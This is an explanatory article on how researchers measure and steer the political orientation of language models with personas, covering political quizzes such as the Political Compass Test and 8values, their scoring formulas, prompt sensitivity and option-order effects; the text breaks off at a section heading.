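# Measuring and steering the political and economic orientation of language models with personas

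## What it means for a language model to have a political orientation

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. A chat model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a language model that its developer has adapted for conversation. People ask chat models about political topics such as taxes, abortion and immigration, and since ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, researchers have tried to establish whether the answers lean in a political direction. They usually adapt the method of online political quizzes. They give the model a set of statements, record whether it agrees with each, and convert the answers into a position on a chart. They use "political orientation" to mean that position or a comparable summary of the answers.

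A model's position on the chart depends on what comes before the questions. If researchers tell the model to answer as a socialist or as a libertarian, its position usually changes. A persona is a description, placed in the prompt, of who the model should answer as. It can be a two-word label or a full biography.

### How a chat model produces an answer

Developers train a chat model in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model learns from a huge quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model, which will continue any document it receives, such as a news article or an argument on a web forum. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's research blog, argues that predicting such text well requires modelling the people in it. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, for instance, a base model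 needs something like a model of Obama.

Formatting a base model's input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" turns the model into a rudimentary chatbot. The user's turn contains the question, and the model writes the Assistant's turn one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. The choice is normally partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

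In the next stage, post-training, developers take many such dialogues and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the Assistant's replies are closer to what they want. People often take part by ranking alternative replies. A political lean could enter the model through their judgements as well as through the pre-training text.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or platform places before the conversation. Since the model continues the whole document, a system prompt that begins "You are a trade union organiser" changes which replies are likely. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks the company's own instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines in that document. Giving a model a political persona is therefore an ordinary use of the product and requires no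 special access.

### A pattern of answers

A position on the chart shows how a model answered particular questions, in a particular format and under particular instructions. This is a narrower claim than a statement of what the model believes. Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as something like a character in a story that the language model generates. They think it sensible to discuss the character's beliefs and values, but "fraught" to attribute them to the program underneath. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology one can discuss although he is not real. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour this account explains, but the measurements do not depend on it.

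Asking a model about its politics does not settle what its orientation is, because its self-description can differ from its answers to specific questions. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT denies holding political views when asked directly, but its answers to questionnaires lean left. In *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025), ChatGPT placed itself on a left-right scale and then answered 16 questions on political economy, and researchers compared its answers with people's answers in a European survey. ChatGPT's answers were further left than its self-placement, most of all on the environment, civil rights and inequality. People also misplace themselves, but their self-placement and answers presumably come from the same convictions, whereas post-training may have shaped a model's self-description separately from its other answers.

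### Why the chart has two axes

Newspapers and voters mostly describe politics on a single line from left to right. *Which way from left to right?* (2018) notes that much research finds that describing the preferences of West European citizens takes two dimensions, one economic and one social or cultural. Gidron and Tichelbaecker, in *The European Ideological Space in Voters' Own Words*, trace the scheme's popularity among political scientists to Herbert Kitschelt's 1994 work on social democratic parties. The economic dimension is about how much the state should intervene through taxes, redistribution and regulation. The social or cultural dimension runs, in Kitschelt's terms, from libertarian to authoritarian. The issues it covers have shifted over the decades from religion to feminism and the environment, and later to immigration and national identity.

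The Political Compass, the website behind the 62-statement Political Compass Test (PCT) that most of this research uses, argues against a single left-right line with the example of France's National Front. Commentators call the party far right, yet its economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the French Socialists'. Placing it on a single line means either ignoring one of these facts or averaging the two into a misleading position in the middle.

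The two axes form four quadrants, and an older page of The Political Compass gives a well-known figure as an example of each. The authoritarian left, represented by Stalin, wants the state to run the economy and to put its own interests above the individual's. The libertarian left, represented by Gandhi, combines socialist economics with a high value on personal freedom. Pinochet, who combined free markets with violent repression, represents the authoritarian right. The libertarian right, represented by Milton Friedman, wants low taxes, little regulation and a state that stays out of private life. On this chart, "libertarian" refers only to the social axis, so a libertarian can be a socialist, although American readers usually associate the word with free-market economics.

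Dividing political issues into economic and cultural ones is crude, because people in different countries draw the line differently. When Gidron and Tichelbaecker surveyed people in ten Western countries, close to 30% of Germans mentioned the environment when asked about economic disputes, but hardly anyone in Greece did. When the question was about culture, about 40% of Germans and Italians mentioned immigration, compared with 11% of Poles. A model's stance on carbon taxes may therefore count as economic or cultural depending on who wrote the questionnaire, which matters because the environment featured heavily in the earliest findings about ChatGPT.

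### The first audits

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave ChatGPT four political quizzes soon after its release and reported in Reason's *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?* that all four classified its answers as left-leaning. A larger study from January 2023, *The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023), used the PCT and two voting advice applications, Germany's Wahl-O-Mat (38 statements) and the Netherlands' StemWijzer (30 statements). Voting advice applications are public questionnaires that match a person's answers to the positions of political parties. The paper gives a total of 630 statements, but the three questionnaires contain only 130. The other 500 correspond to five further runs of the German statements and the PCT. One run was an exact repeat, and the others changed the order, tone, wording or language.

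ChatGPT's answers to the German statements agreed most with the Greens (72.4%), then with the Socialists (67.1%), and least with the Nationalists (38.2%). The Greens came first or joint first in every run, but the scores were less stable, and the Greens' score fell to 65.8% when the same prompts were repeated. In the Dutch results, the model also agreed most with the green party, GroenLinks. On the PCT, it agreed that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime and disagreed that the rich pay too much tax. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), a later review and critique of such tests by Paul Röttger and colleagues, puts the resulting position at about -7 on the economic axis and -5 on the social axis. The economic axis runs from -10 (left) to +10 (right), and the social axis from -10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

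One of the paper's comparisons is weaker than the rest. Hartmann and colleagues report that ChatGPT favoured the German Socialists by 13.7 percentage points more than the voters did in 2021. To get there they turned the agreement scores into vote probabilities by dividing each party's score by the sum for all six:

p(i) = Aᵢ / (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₆)

For a respondent who agreed equally with every party, the formula would give each party 16.7%. That is already about 11 points above the Socialists' real share of around 5%, so most of the gap comes from the formula. The ranking of the parties is more reliable than the percentages.

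In *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (March 2023), Rozado reported on 15 political tests. Fourteen placed ChatGPT left of centre, and the Nolan Test placed it in the centre. He entered the questions by hand, often adding "please choose one of the following" to push the model towards a stance. The January version of ChatGPT refused some questions from one quiz, so he used answers from a December version. He had also seen results on two of his four original tests move towards the centre within about two weeks of the release, so a test result describes a particular version of a model on a particular date.

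These studies all tested one product. *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) covered 24 chat models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba. Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado ran 11 tests ten times on each model, for a total of 2,640 runs. The average PCT position was -3.69 on the economic axis and -4.19 on the social axis, and the Nolan Test again gave a different result from the other tests. It is striking that models from so many developers scored in the same region, and Rozado could not explain why. Five base models scored near the centre, which might suggest that post-training introduces the lean, but random answers also score near the centre, and the base models' replies were often incoherent.

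Rozado warns more generally that a respondent can score in the centre by holding moderate views throughout or by holding strong views that cancel out. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the second pattern in Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok's overall lean in political conversations was moderate, but its replies were conservative on security and national strength and liberal on social justice.

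### From one position to many

The main results of each of these audits gave a model one position per test. Some researchers had also begun to assign models political roles. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) found that GPT-4 took on assigned positions even when they conflicted with its usual left-libertarian answers, while GPT-3.5 had trouble keeping libertarian and authoritarian roles apart. In December 2024, Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues used personas on a much larger scale in *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They objected that earlier work had treated models as "single entities with fixed viewpoints", and had four small open models answer the PCT as each of 200,000 invented people described in a collection called PersonaHub.

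Most personas fell in the left-libertarian quadrant. Three of the four models had similar clusters, while Zephyr's was tighter and nearer the centre. No cluster was centred on the position its model took without a persona. Even descriptions not written to be political shifted the answers, so a model's default position is a poor guide to how it will answer with a persona.

The researchers then added the words "right authoritarian" or "left libertarian" to every description and measured the average change. Positive numbers in the table are shifts to the right or towards authoritarianism.

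| Model | "Right authoritarian": economic, social | "Left libertarian": economic, social |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | +1.18, +2.26 | -2.18, -1.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.19, +3.20 | +0.16, +0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.29, +2.44 | -0.15, +0.47 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | +1.60, +1.13 | -1.99, -1.27 |

Bernardelle and colleagues summarise this as large shifts towards the right-authoritarian corner and limited ones towards the left-libertarian corner, but their figures show that pattern only in Llama and Qwen. Mistral and Zephyr moved slightly further under the left-libertarian label than under the right-authoritarian one. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that the models already leaned left-libertarian and so had less distance to cover. That could explain a small shift, but not why Llama and Qwen moved towards authority on the social axis under the left-libertarian label.

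### Three questions, and who is asking

When a language model can adopt personas, its political orientation involves separate questions: where the model sits by default, how far a persona can move it, and whether the position it moves to resembles that of real people who hold the view. Knowing the answer to one helps little in answering the others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had left-libertarian defaults but differed in how well they took on other roles. A model told to answer as a conservative might move far to the right yet express a set of opinions that few conservatives hold. Bernardelle and colleagues state that comparing personas with the politics of real populations was not their main aim.

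Evidence that language models' opinions resemble those of human groups was mixed from early on. Lisa Argyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could predict the survey answers of different demographic groups with high accuracy. *Personality testing of large language models* summarises work from the same year by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, which found that models came closer to the opinions of a given American group when answering as members of it. Without such prompts, the models' opinions were nearest to those of more educated and wealthier Americans.

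Auditors have mostly focused on a model's default political orientation. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, calls for independent platforms to monitor political bias and publish their findings. But many people use a model through a company's product, which adds its own system prompt, and an audit of the model without that prompt can miss what those users see.

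Developers of personalised assistants have a different worry. Their products adapt to the user by design, so developers need to know how easily the answers shift, including when nobody has asked for a shift. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* examines whether ChatGPT's answers change with the user's inferred politics. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, warns of personalised echo chambers.

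Social scientists who want to use models in place of survey respondents need, above all, the models' answers to resemble those of the people they simulate. A model whose answers shift readily with a persona is of no use to them if its simulated conservatives do not answer as real conservatives do.

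## Choosing a questionnaire and turning answers into coordinates

Researchers usually take their questions, and the rule for turning a model's answers into numbers, from existing quizzes and surveys written for people. These differ in their axes, the answers they allow and what a middle score means.

| Instrument | Questions and answers | Result | Meaning of the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | 62 statements, four options, no neutral | Two axes, -10 to +10 | Left and right answers cancel, as do libertarian and authoritarian ones |
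| 8values | 70 statements, five options including neutral | Four axes, 0 to 100 | Neutral answers, or answers that cancel |
| Lester's quiz | 20 yes/no questions | Two scores, 0 to 10 | Yes to half the questions |
| Wahl-O-Mat | 38 statements: agree, neutral or disagree | Percentage agreement with each party | None |
| OpinionQA | Survey questions with various options | Similarity to the answers of groups of people | None |
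| Item response theory scale | Any set of questions | Estimated position on a fitted scale | Usually the average respondent |

### The PCT, 8values and a confusion of names

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* divides the PCT's 62 statements into 14 about the economy, 18 about personal social values, 12 about wider society, 7 about the respondent's country and the world, 6 about sex and 5 about religion. Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". There is no neutral option, so a model has to agree or disagree with statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", or fail to answer.

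The reasons to use the PCT are mostly practical. So many studies have used it that a new result is easy to compare with old ones. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which collected millions of answers from models with personas, adds that fixed options keep the answers short, and that open-ended replies would have made a study of that size impractical. It also cites Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on different tests, which is a reason to trust the direction of a PCT score but not its size. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared five models' answers in English, Spanish and French. When they switched to another questionnaire, the gaps between languages changed in size and sometimes in direction.

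8values is a newer quiz, whose development began in April 2017 according to Know Your Meme, a website about internet culture. It has a neutral option and four axes: economic, diplomatic, government and society. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, describe the scoring of a questionnaire of this type. The five answers count from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and each statement has a weight on each axis. Adding up the weighted answers gives a sum S for each axis, which the quiz compares with M, the largest sum possible:

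score = 100 × (M + S) / (2M)

A respondent who is neutral throughout has S = 0 and scores 50 on every axis. If S is half its maximum on an axis, the score is 75. Bućan and colleagues leave out refusals and unreadable answers, and reduce M to match, so that a refusal does not count as a neutral opinion.

The extra axes can separate views that the PCT combines. A religious traditionalist who distrusts the state could score low on the society axis (towards tradition) and high on the government axis (towards liberty), but would get a single number on the PCT's social axis.

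Papers differ in which end of an 8values axis they report, so readers have to check. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) used the version on the quiz site IDRlabs, where the two ends of an axis add up to 100%, so a model that scores 86% for equality scores 14% for markets. The paper gives scores for "nation" and "tradition", whereas other papers give scores for the opposite ends, "world" and "progress". A score of 70 on the society axis can mean progressive in one paper and traditional in another.

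The name of the questionnaire can mislead too. Bućan and colleagues call their 70 statements "Political Compass items", but their methods section places them in the "Political Compass/8values tradition". The PCT has 62 statements with four answer options each, while 8values has 70 with five, so these counts show which test a paper used. Mixing up the tests reverses the economic result, because a high score means right-wing on the PCT and left-wing on 8values. Bućan and colleagues also chose the economic and society axes for their main chart to make it comparable with the charts of Rozado and of Hartmann and colleagues. But the PCT's social axis is closer to the government axis of 8values than to its society axis, so the charts are less comparable than the paper suggests.

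### Lester's freedom questions

The name "Political Compass" is older than the website. Lester (1996), in *The political compass (and why libertarianism is not right-wing)*, used it for a chart of how much freedom from the state a person favours. The chart builds on the work of David Nolan, after whom the Nolan Test in Rozado's audits is named. Lester's quiz has twenty yes/no questions and gives a point for each yes. Ten are about personal choice, such as whether all drugs should be legal, and ten are about property, such as whether the state should stop using taxes to subsidise industries.

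Lester plots the personal score p against the property score q and turns the chart by 45 degrees, so that height depends on p + q and left-right position on q - p. Someone who answers yes to everything ends up at the top, which Lester calls "north-wing" or libertarian. Someone who wants free choice in personal matters and state control of property ends up on the left. On this chart, unlike on the PCT, a libertarian has to favour free markets.

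The quiz is easy to score by hand, and a model can easily answer yes or no. But every yes counts towards freedom, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will look libertarian. The questions also become extreme quickly. A supporter of free markets who wants to end subsidies and trade barriers, but would keep state schools, welfare and taxes, might score only 3 out of 10 on property. Lester concedes that the questions are few and selective, that they may misplace some readers, and that the line between personal and property choices is "conceptually dubious". One of the personal questions is whether employers may discriminate on any basis they like, which many people would call an economic issue. The quiz seems better suited to checking whether a libertarian persona accepts the extreme conclusions of its principles than to placing a mainstream model.

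### Questionnaires with a human point of comparison

Voting advice applications and opinion surveys compare the model with actual parties or people instead of placing it at a point on a chart. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes the official matching rule of Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. The respondent earns 2 points when they and the party take the same position, 1 when exactly one of them is neutral, and 0 when they take opposite positions. With 38 statements the maximum is 76 points, and the percentage agreement is the points earned divided by 76.

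Under this rule, random answers produce at least 50% agreement with every party on average. If the party takes a side, a respondent who picks at random from the three answers earns an average of (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1 point out of a possible 2. If the party is neutral, the average rises to (2 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 1.33, so random answers agree more with parties that are often neutral. The natural benchmark for ChatGPT's 72.4% agreement with the Greens in 2023 is therefore about 50%.

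Because the parties supply their own positions, these applications also provide useful targets for personas. The statements cover current disputes, but only for one country and one election, so a model that matches the German Greens has no obvious place on a chart of Brazilian politics.

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, so it includes ordinary people's answers. Researchers can measure how similar a model is to a group, such as Democrats or older Americans, by comparing how their answers are distributed over the options. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* used OpinionQA as a check because language models had not written its questions and were not needed to judge the answers. OpinionQA's weakness is again its range, since the surveys cover American issues and groups.

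### Scales built with item response theory

The designers of a quiz decide how much each answer counts. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, estimates this from the answers of many respondents. It assumes that each respondent has a position on a scale, written θ, and that the chance of agreeing with a statement depends on it. In the two-parameter model,

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

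The number b is the statement's difficulty. In an exam, difficulty is the ability a question requires. For a political statement, it is the position at which a respondent is equally likely to agree or disagree. On a scale where higher means more free-market, a call to abolish all taxes has a higher difficulty than a call to stop subsidising art. The number a, the discrimination, determines how sharply agreement rises around that position.

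Suppose two statements both have a difficulty of 1, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second 0.5. Respondents at positions 0, 1 and 2 will agree with the first statement 12%, 50% and 88% of the time, and with the second 38%, 50% and 62% of the time. An answer to the first statement gives much more information about the respondent's position, so it counts for more. Difficulty matters most when respondents have answered different questions, as happens when models refuse some of them, because agreeing with seven extreme statements indicates a more extreme position than agreeing with seven mild ones.

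Researchers extend the same idea to questions with more than two options. The partial credit model describes the chance of choosing each option rather than the one below it, and the graded response model describes the chance of choosing each option or a higher one.

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) applied IRT to 105 statements and six models, all of them versions of GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.2 1B. It first used the two-parameter model to describe whether an LLM answered at all, then a partial credit model to estimate the lean of the answers given. This separates declining to answer from giving moderate answers, which a simple sum of answers cannot do. But six models are very few respondents. Estimating difficulty and discrimination well requires respondents with many different positions, which repeated runs of the same model do not provide.

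An IRT model fits the data equally well when its scale is flipped, so researchers also have to decide which end is left and which is right. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which fits a graded response model to surveys of people in 155 countries, uses language models to set the direction. Personas with known positions answer each question three times, and the researchers keep any answer that comes up at least twice. If personas further along the scale tend to give lower answers, the researchers reverse the question. In a test on social liberalism with 115,173 human respondents, this procedure reversed the questions from the Dutch and German election studies, which had been running in the wrong direction, and the model then fitted the data better. The human answers still determine the final estimates. But using language models to set the direction would be somewhat circular for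 a scale meant to measure other language models.

### How the PCT computes a position

The makers of the PCT do not publish their scoring rule. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out from the outside. They filled in 372 answer sheets at random, submitted them to the website and recorded the two coordinates it returned for each. They then fitted a linear model, in which every answer adds a fixed amount to a coordinate:

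coordinate = constant + w₁(answer 1) + w₂(answer 2) + … + w₆₂(answer 62)

Here w₁(answer 1) is the number of points that the chosen answer to the first statement contributes, and so on. The researchers fitted the model to 322 of the sheets and used it to predict the scores on the other 50. The predictions were accurate enough that, for practical purposes, the scoring rule is no longer secret. R², the share of the variation in scores that the model accounts for, was above 0.9999 on both axes, and the typical error was about 0.003 points on a scale 20 points wide.

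Eighteen statements affect only the economic axis and 43 affect only the social axis. Moving from one extreme answer to the other changes the economic score by 1.11 points on average for an economic statement, and the social score by 0.47 points for a social one. The totals come to about the full width of each axis:

18 × 1.11 = 19.98

43 × 0.47 = 20.21

The small excess in the second product comes from rounding. The remaining statement, that a genuine free market requires limits on monopolies by "predator multinationals", affects neither score. Debevc and colleagues confirmed this by trying all four answers on the website. An earlier reconstruction by another team counted 17 economic and 45 social statements.

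Levy Yeyati and colleagues use the same split of 18, 43 and one. They add up weights for the chosen answers and convert the sums with formulas from a 2024 paper by Fabio Motoki and colleagues:

economic score = (economic sum)/8 + 0.38

social score = (social sum)/19.5 + 2.41

The unequal weights come from the divisors in these formulas. Before division, an economic statement is worth about 1.11 × 8 = 8.9 and a social one about 0.47 × 19.5 = 9.2, so the two are nearly equal. Dividing the economic sum by 8 and the social sum by 19.5 spreads the 18 economic statements over the same 20 points as the 43 social ones.

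Changing a single economic answer can therefore move a model's economic score by more than a point. In the PersonaHub experiment, adding "right authoritarian" to the persona descriptions raised Mistral's economic score by an average of 1.18 points. Reversing one answer per persona would have about the same effect, but so could smaller changes to several answers.

The weights also explain how answers that ignore the content of the statements can produce a political position. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picks the first option in the list would score about (0.0, +4.36), in the middle economically and well into the authoritarian half of the chart. On the economic axis, agreeing moves the score left for half of the 18 statements and right for the other half, so identical answers cancel. On the social axis, agreeing moves the score one way for 31 statements and the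 other way for 12, which leaves 19 statements after cancellation. Each of these can move the score about 0.235 (half of 0.47) from the midpoint, for a total of about 4.5, close to the calculated figure. If the researcher lists the options in reverse, always picking the first one gives a libertarian score of about the same size.

### What a score near the centre means

A model that answers at random will score (0, 0) on average. Each statement that counts has two answers on each side of its axis, so random choices push the score in both directions equally often. A central score can therefore come from a model whose answers do not depend on the statements, as well as from the moderate or mutually cancelling views that Rozado described.

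Debevc and colleagues found a clear case of a model that does not respond to the content of the statements. Without a persona, Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the eight models they tested, chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for 79% of the economic statements and 78% of the social ones. Its answers had no consistent direction, because directional agreement, the share of answers that point towards a chosen ideology, was 0.50 on both axes, which is what chance would produce. The model's average score over 300 versions of the prompt was near the centre, so someone looking only at the chart might call it moderate.

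A central score is evidence of centrism only if the individual answers are consistent with it. Researchers can check whether the model gives the same answer to a statement when they reverse the options, and whether most of its answers are the milder "agree" and "disagree". A score far from the centre is easier to interpret, provided researchers have averaged over different orders of the options, which cancels out habits such as always picking the first one. Averaging does not cancel out a habit of always agreeing, which can still produce a score far from the centre.

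Random answers score zero on average, but a single set of random answers can score some distance from zero, especially on the economic axis. Debevc and colleagues give a variance of 3.91 for the economic score and 1.54 for the social score, which correspond to standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points. On the economic axis, roughly a third of random answer sheets would score more than 2 points left or right of zero. A score of -2 on that axis in a single run is therefore not enough evidence that a model leans left.

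The economic score is noisier because it depends on fewer, more heavily weighted statements. With n statements of weight w, the variance of random answers is proportional to n × w². Since n × w is about 20 on both axes, the variance is roughly proportional to w. The weight is 1.11 on the economic axis and 0.47 on the other, a ratio of about 2.4, which is close to the actual variance ratio of 2.5. Averaging over ten independent random answer sheets reduces the standard deviations to about 0.6 and 0.4 points, respectively. The models that Debevc and colleagues tested varied by similar amounts on both axes because their economic scores varied less between prompts.

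### An old questionnaire with an arbitrary zero

The PCT has been online since 2001, and Debevc and colleagues know of no substantial revision to its statements or weights. Some of the statements, which *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) reprints, have aged. One is about a "worrying fusion of information and entertainment". Another is that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime, which was a reform proposal in 2001 and has been the law in Canada since 2018. A model that agrees with it now earns the same libertarian points as a respondent who agreed in 2001. The statements have also been public for so long that they may be in models' training data.

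The Political Compass describes its test as applicable to "all democracies". Debevc and colleagues, who gave it to models in 14 languages, think its makers designed it mainly for Western politics and that its axes may fit other countries less well. For example, "Controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment" reflects a familiar dispute between Western parties, but answers to it may be a poor measure of left and right in a country whose parties divide over religion or region.

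The PCT's zero point is not the average of any population, so a score of -3 means only that the weighted answers add up to -3. The public of a particular country might also average -3, in which case a model with that score would be typical of that country. A quiz from Pew Research Center (2012) does use a population average as its centre. Pew weighted its 12 questions by how closely the answers tracked party identification among American voters, and set the centre at the average registered voter's score, so someone left of centre on that quiz is to the left of the average registered voter in 2012.

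Whether this matters depends on the claim. To say that a model is to the left of the public, a researcher needs the public's answers to the same questions. A researcher can show that a persona moved a model 4 points to the right using only its scores with and without the persona, because the zero point cancels out in the difference. The weights still affect the difference, so a move of 4 points takes the equivalent of about four completely reversed answers on the economic axis and eight or nine on the social axis.

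## Taking a reading of the model without a persona

A model's baseline is its measured position when the prompt contains no persona. Researchers measure the effect of a persona from that point, so an error in the baseline carries over into every displacement they report. Putting each question to the model once is not enough, because the answers also change with details of the prompt that have nothing to do with politics. A careful reading takes six steps:

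1. Fix the wording of the statements and of every prompt version before testing, and record the model version, date and settings.
2. Collect the answers, either by asking repeatedly or by reading the probability of each answer from the model.
3. Reverse the order of the options and the letters or numbers that label them.
4. Repeat the questionnaire over many prompt versions.
5. Log refusals and unreadable answers as missing.
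6. Report the spread of the results with their mean.

Most of the audits of 2023 skipped several of these steps. Work published in 2024 and 2025 showed how much difference they make.

### The case against a single prompt

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* reviewed the 12 articles that had used the PCT on language models by February 2024. Ten used forced choice, telling the model to pick one of the four options. Only three tested whether changing the prompt changed the results, and eight did not report settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

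Röttger and colleagues then tested ten models themselves. When they listed the four options but did not insist on a choice, Zephyr and three of the four GPT versions never picked one. Mistral 7B v0.1 picked one most often, for 75.8% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the unusable answers and found that 95% stressed the model's inability to hold opinions and 63% argued both sides, but only 6% refused to answer. Insisting on a choice worked on only some models. GPT-3.5 then gave a usable answer at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 still gave almost none.

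They also slightly reworded the question before each statement. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" the statements, instead of for its "perspective", moved it from (-3.6, -5.2) to (-6.0, -3.5). A similar change moved GPT-3.5 from (-1.5, -1.9) to (-3.2, -4.4). Both moves cover about 3 points on the chart, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the PCT website's 2020 chart. Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, so the quadrant was more dependable than the exact coordinates.

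In the same month, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* that each answer be tested for reliability before it is used. They collected 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries and wrote three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite of each. They used six different instructions, swapped the order of the answer labels, and sampled 30 answers to every prompt. They counted an answer as reliable only if the model clearly favoured one side. With 30 usable answers, that requires a majority of about 22 to 8.

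The table shows some of their results. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A consistent respondent should score close to 1 on paraphrases and well below 0 on negations, because someone who agrees with a statement should disagree with its negation.

| Respondent | Kappa, paraphrase | Kappa, negation | Same answer under all six instructions |
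|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | -0.11 | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | -0.10 | 57.3% |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | -0.27 | 66.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | -0.36 | 51.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | -0.30 | 82.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | -0.36 | 74.8% |
| Six students | 0.90 | -0.69 | not tested |

Llama 2 70B handled paraphrases as well as the students did, but every model was much worse than the students at negation. If a model agrees with both a statement and its negation, neither answer is evidence of a political position. The human benchmark is small (six people and 50 statements), but the gap on negation is wide enough that this hardly matters.

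Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, built reversed statements into the score itself. They gave 11 models 89 statements from the PCT and from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of social attitudes. Each statement came in three versions (original, reworded and politically reversed) with ten ways of asking for a response, and the researchers ran every combination three times, for 88,110 answers. For left-wing and right-wing statements separately, they subtracted the share of disagreement from the share of agreement, and then combined the two results:

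bias = (B_right - B_left) / 2

The result runs from -1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything has B_right = B_left = 1 and scores 0, so a tendency to agree does not count as a political lean. This is useful for GPT-3.5, which agreed both that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support and that the government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for.

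Changing the prompt affected base models most. Llama 2 7B scored as moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt said "Please respond to the provided statement". Most chat models varied less and stayed on the left. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 instead of free text caused the largest shifts, in no consistent direction. Faulborn and colleagues also found that some models, GPT-3.5 in particular, scored further left on the PCT than on the World Values Survey.

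### Sampling answers or reading probabilities

Researchers who can reach a model only through a company's service usually have to sample, which means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With an open model, they can read the probabilities directly. Debevc and colleagues, who tested four sizes each of Gemma 3 (1B to 27B) and Qwen 3 (4B to 32B), ended each prompt where the answer should begin and took the model's raw score, z, for each of the four option labels. They converted the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

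p(option i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃) + e^(z₄))

Multiplying each option's probability by its points and adding up the results over all the statements gives the average position that endless sampling from these four options would produce. The direct readings also took less computing time, about 40 GPU hours for 14 languages, compared with about 672 for English alone when the models wrote out their answers.

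The drawback is that the formula ignores everything except the four options, so refusals disappear from the data. If a model would begin its reply with "As an AI" nine times out of ten, the four options share the remaining 10% of the probability, and the formula scales them up to 100%. Explicit refusals were rare when Debevc and colleagues let their models write freely, so they probably lost little information this way. On a model that often refuses, the same method would produce a precise position from answers the model hardly ever gives.

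### Reversing the options and their labels

A model can favour an option because of its position in the list or its label. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale in half of its prompts to Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and found that the model consistently favoured options later in the list. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested newer models and found mostly small effects, except in GPT-5 mini, which favoured the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view in open text and the last option by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. Since the direction of the effect can change with the format, researchers cannot measure it once and subtract it from later results.

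They can instead cancel it through the design of the test. Debevc and colleagues used four arrangements of the options. The table shows these arrangements applied to two models whose answers don't depend on the statements. One always picks the first option in the list, and the other always answers "A".

| Arrangement | Always picks the first option | Always answers "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
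| Answers reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Labels reversed | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| Both reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

Each model gives both extreme answers equally often, so its average position is the centre of the chart.

Reversing the options leaves a habit of agreeing in place, so cancelling that habit requires reversed statements like those of Faulborn and colleagues. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) makes a related distinction between a pull towards the word "yes" and a tendency to agree with the content.

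### Repeating over many prompt versions

Debevc and colleagues varied the language, the introduction to the task, the instruction, whether the question or the options came first, the style of the labels and the arrangement of the options. These factors give 13,440 possible prompts without a persona, and each has to be run with all 62 statements. The researchers chose 300 of the prompts by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the sample evenly over each factor's settings. Each of the 14 languages appeared about 21 times, and each of the four arrangements about 75 times.

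The sample is large enough to estimate the average position and the separate effect of each factor, but not to estimate reliably how the factors combine, for example whether one instruction has an unusual effect only in Persian. The researchers also ran each model at three levels of numerical precision, because many people run compressed versions to save memory. They found that compression mattered less than language or wording, especially in the larger models.

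### Two kinds of variation, and why temperature 0 hides one

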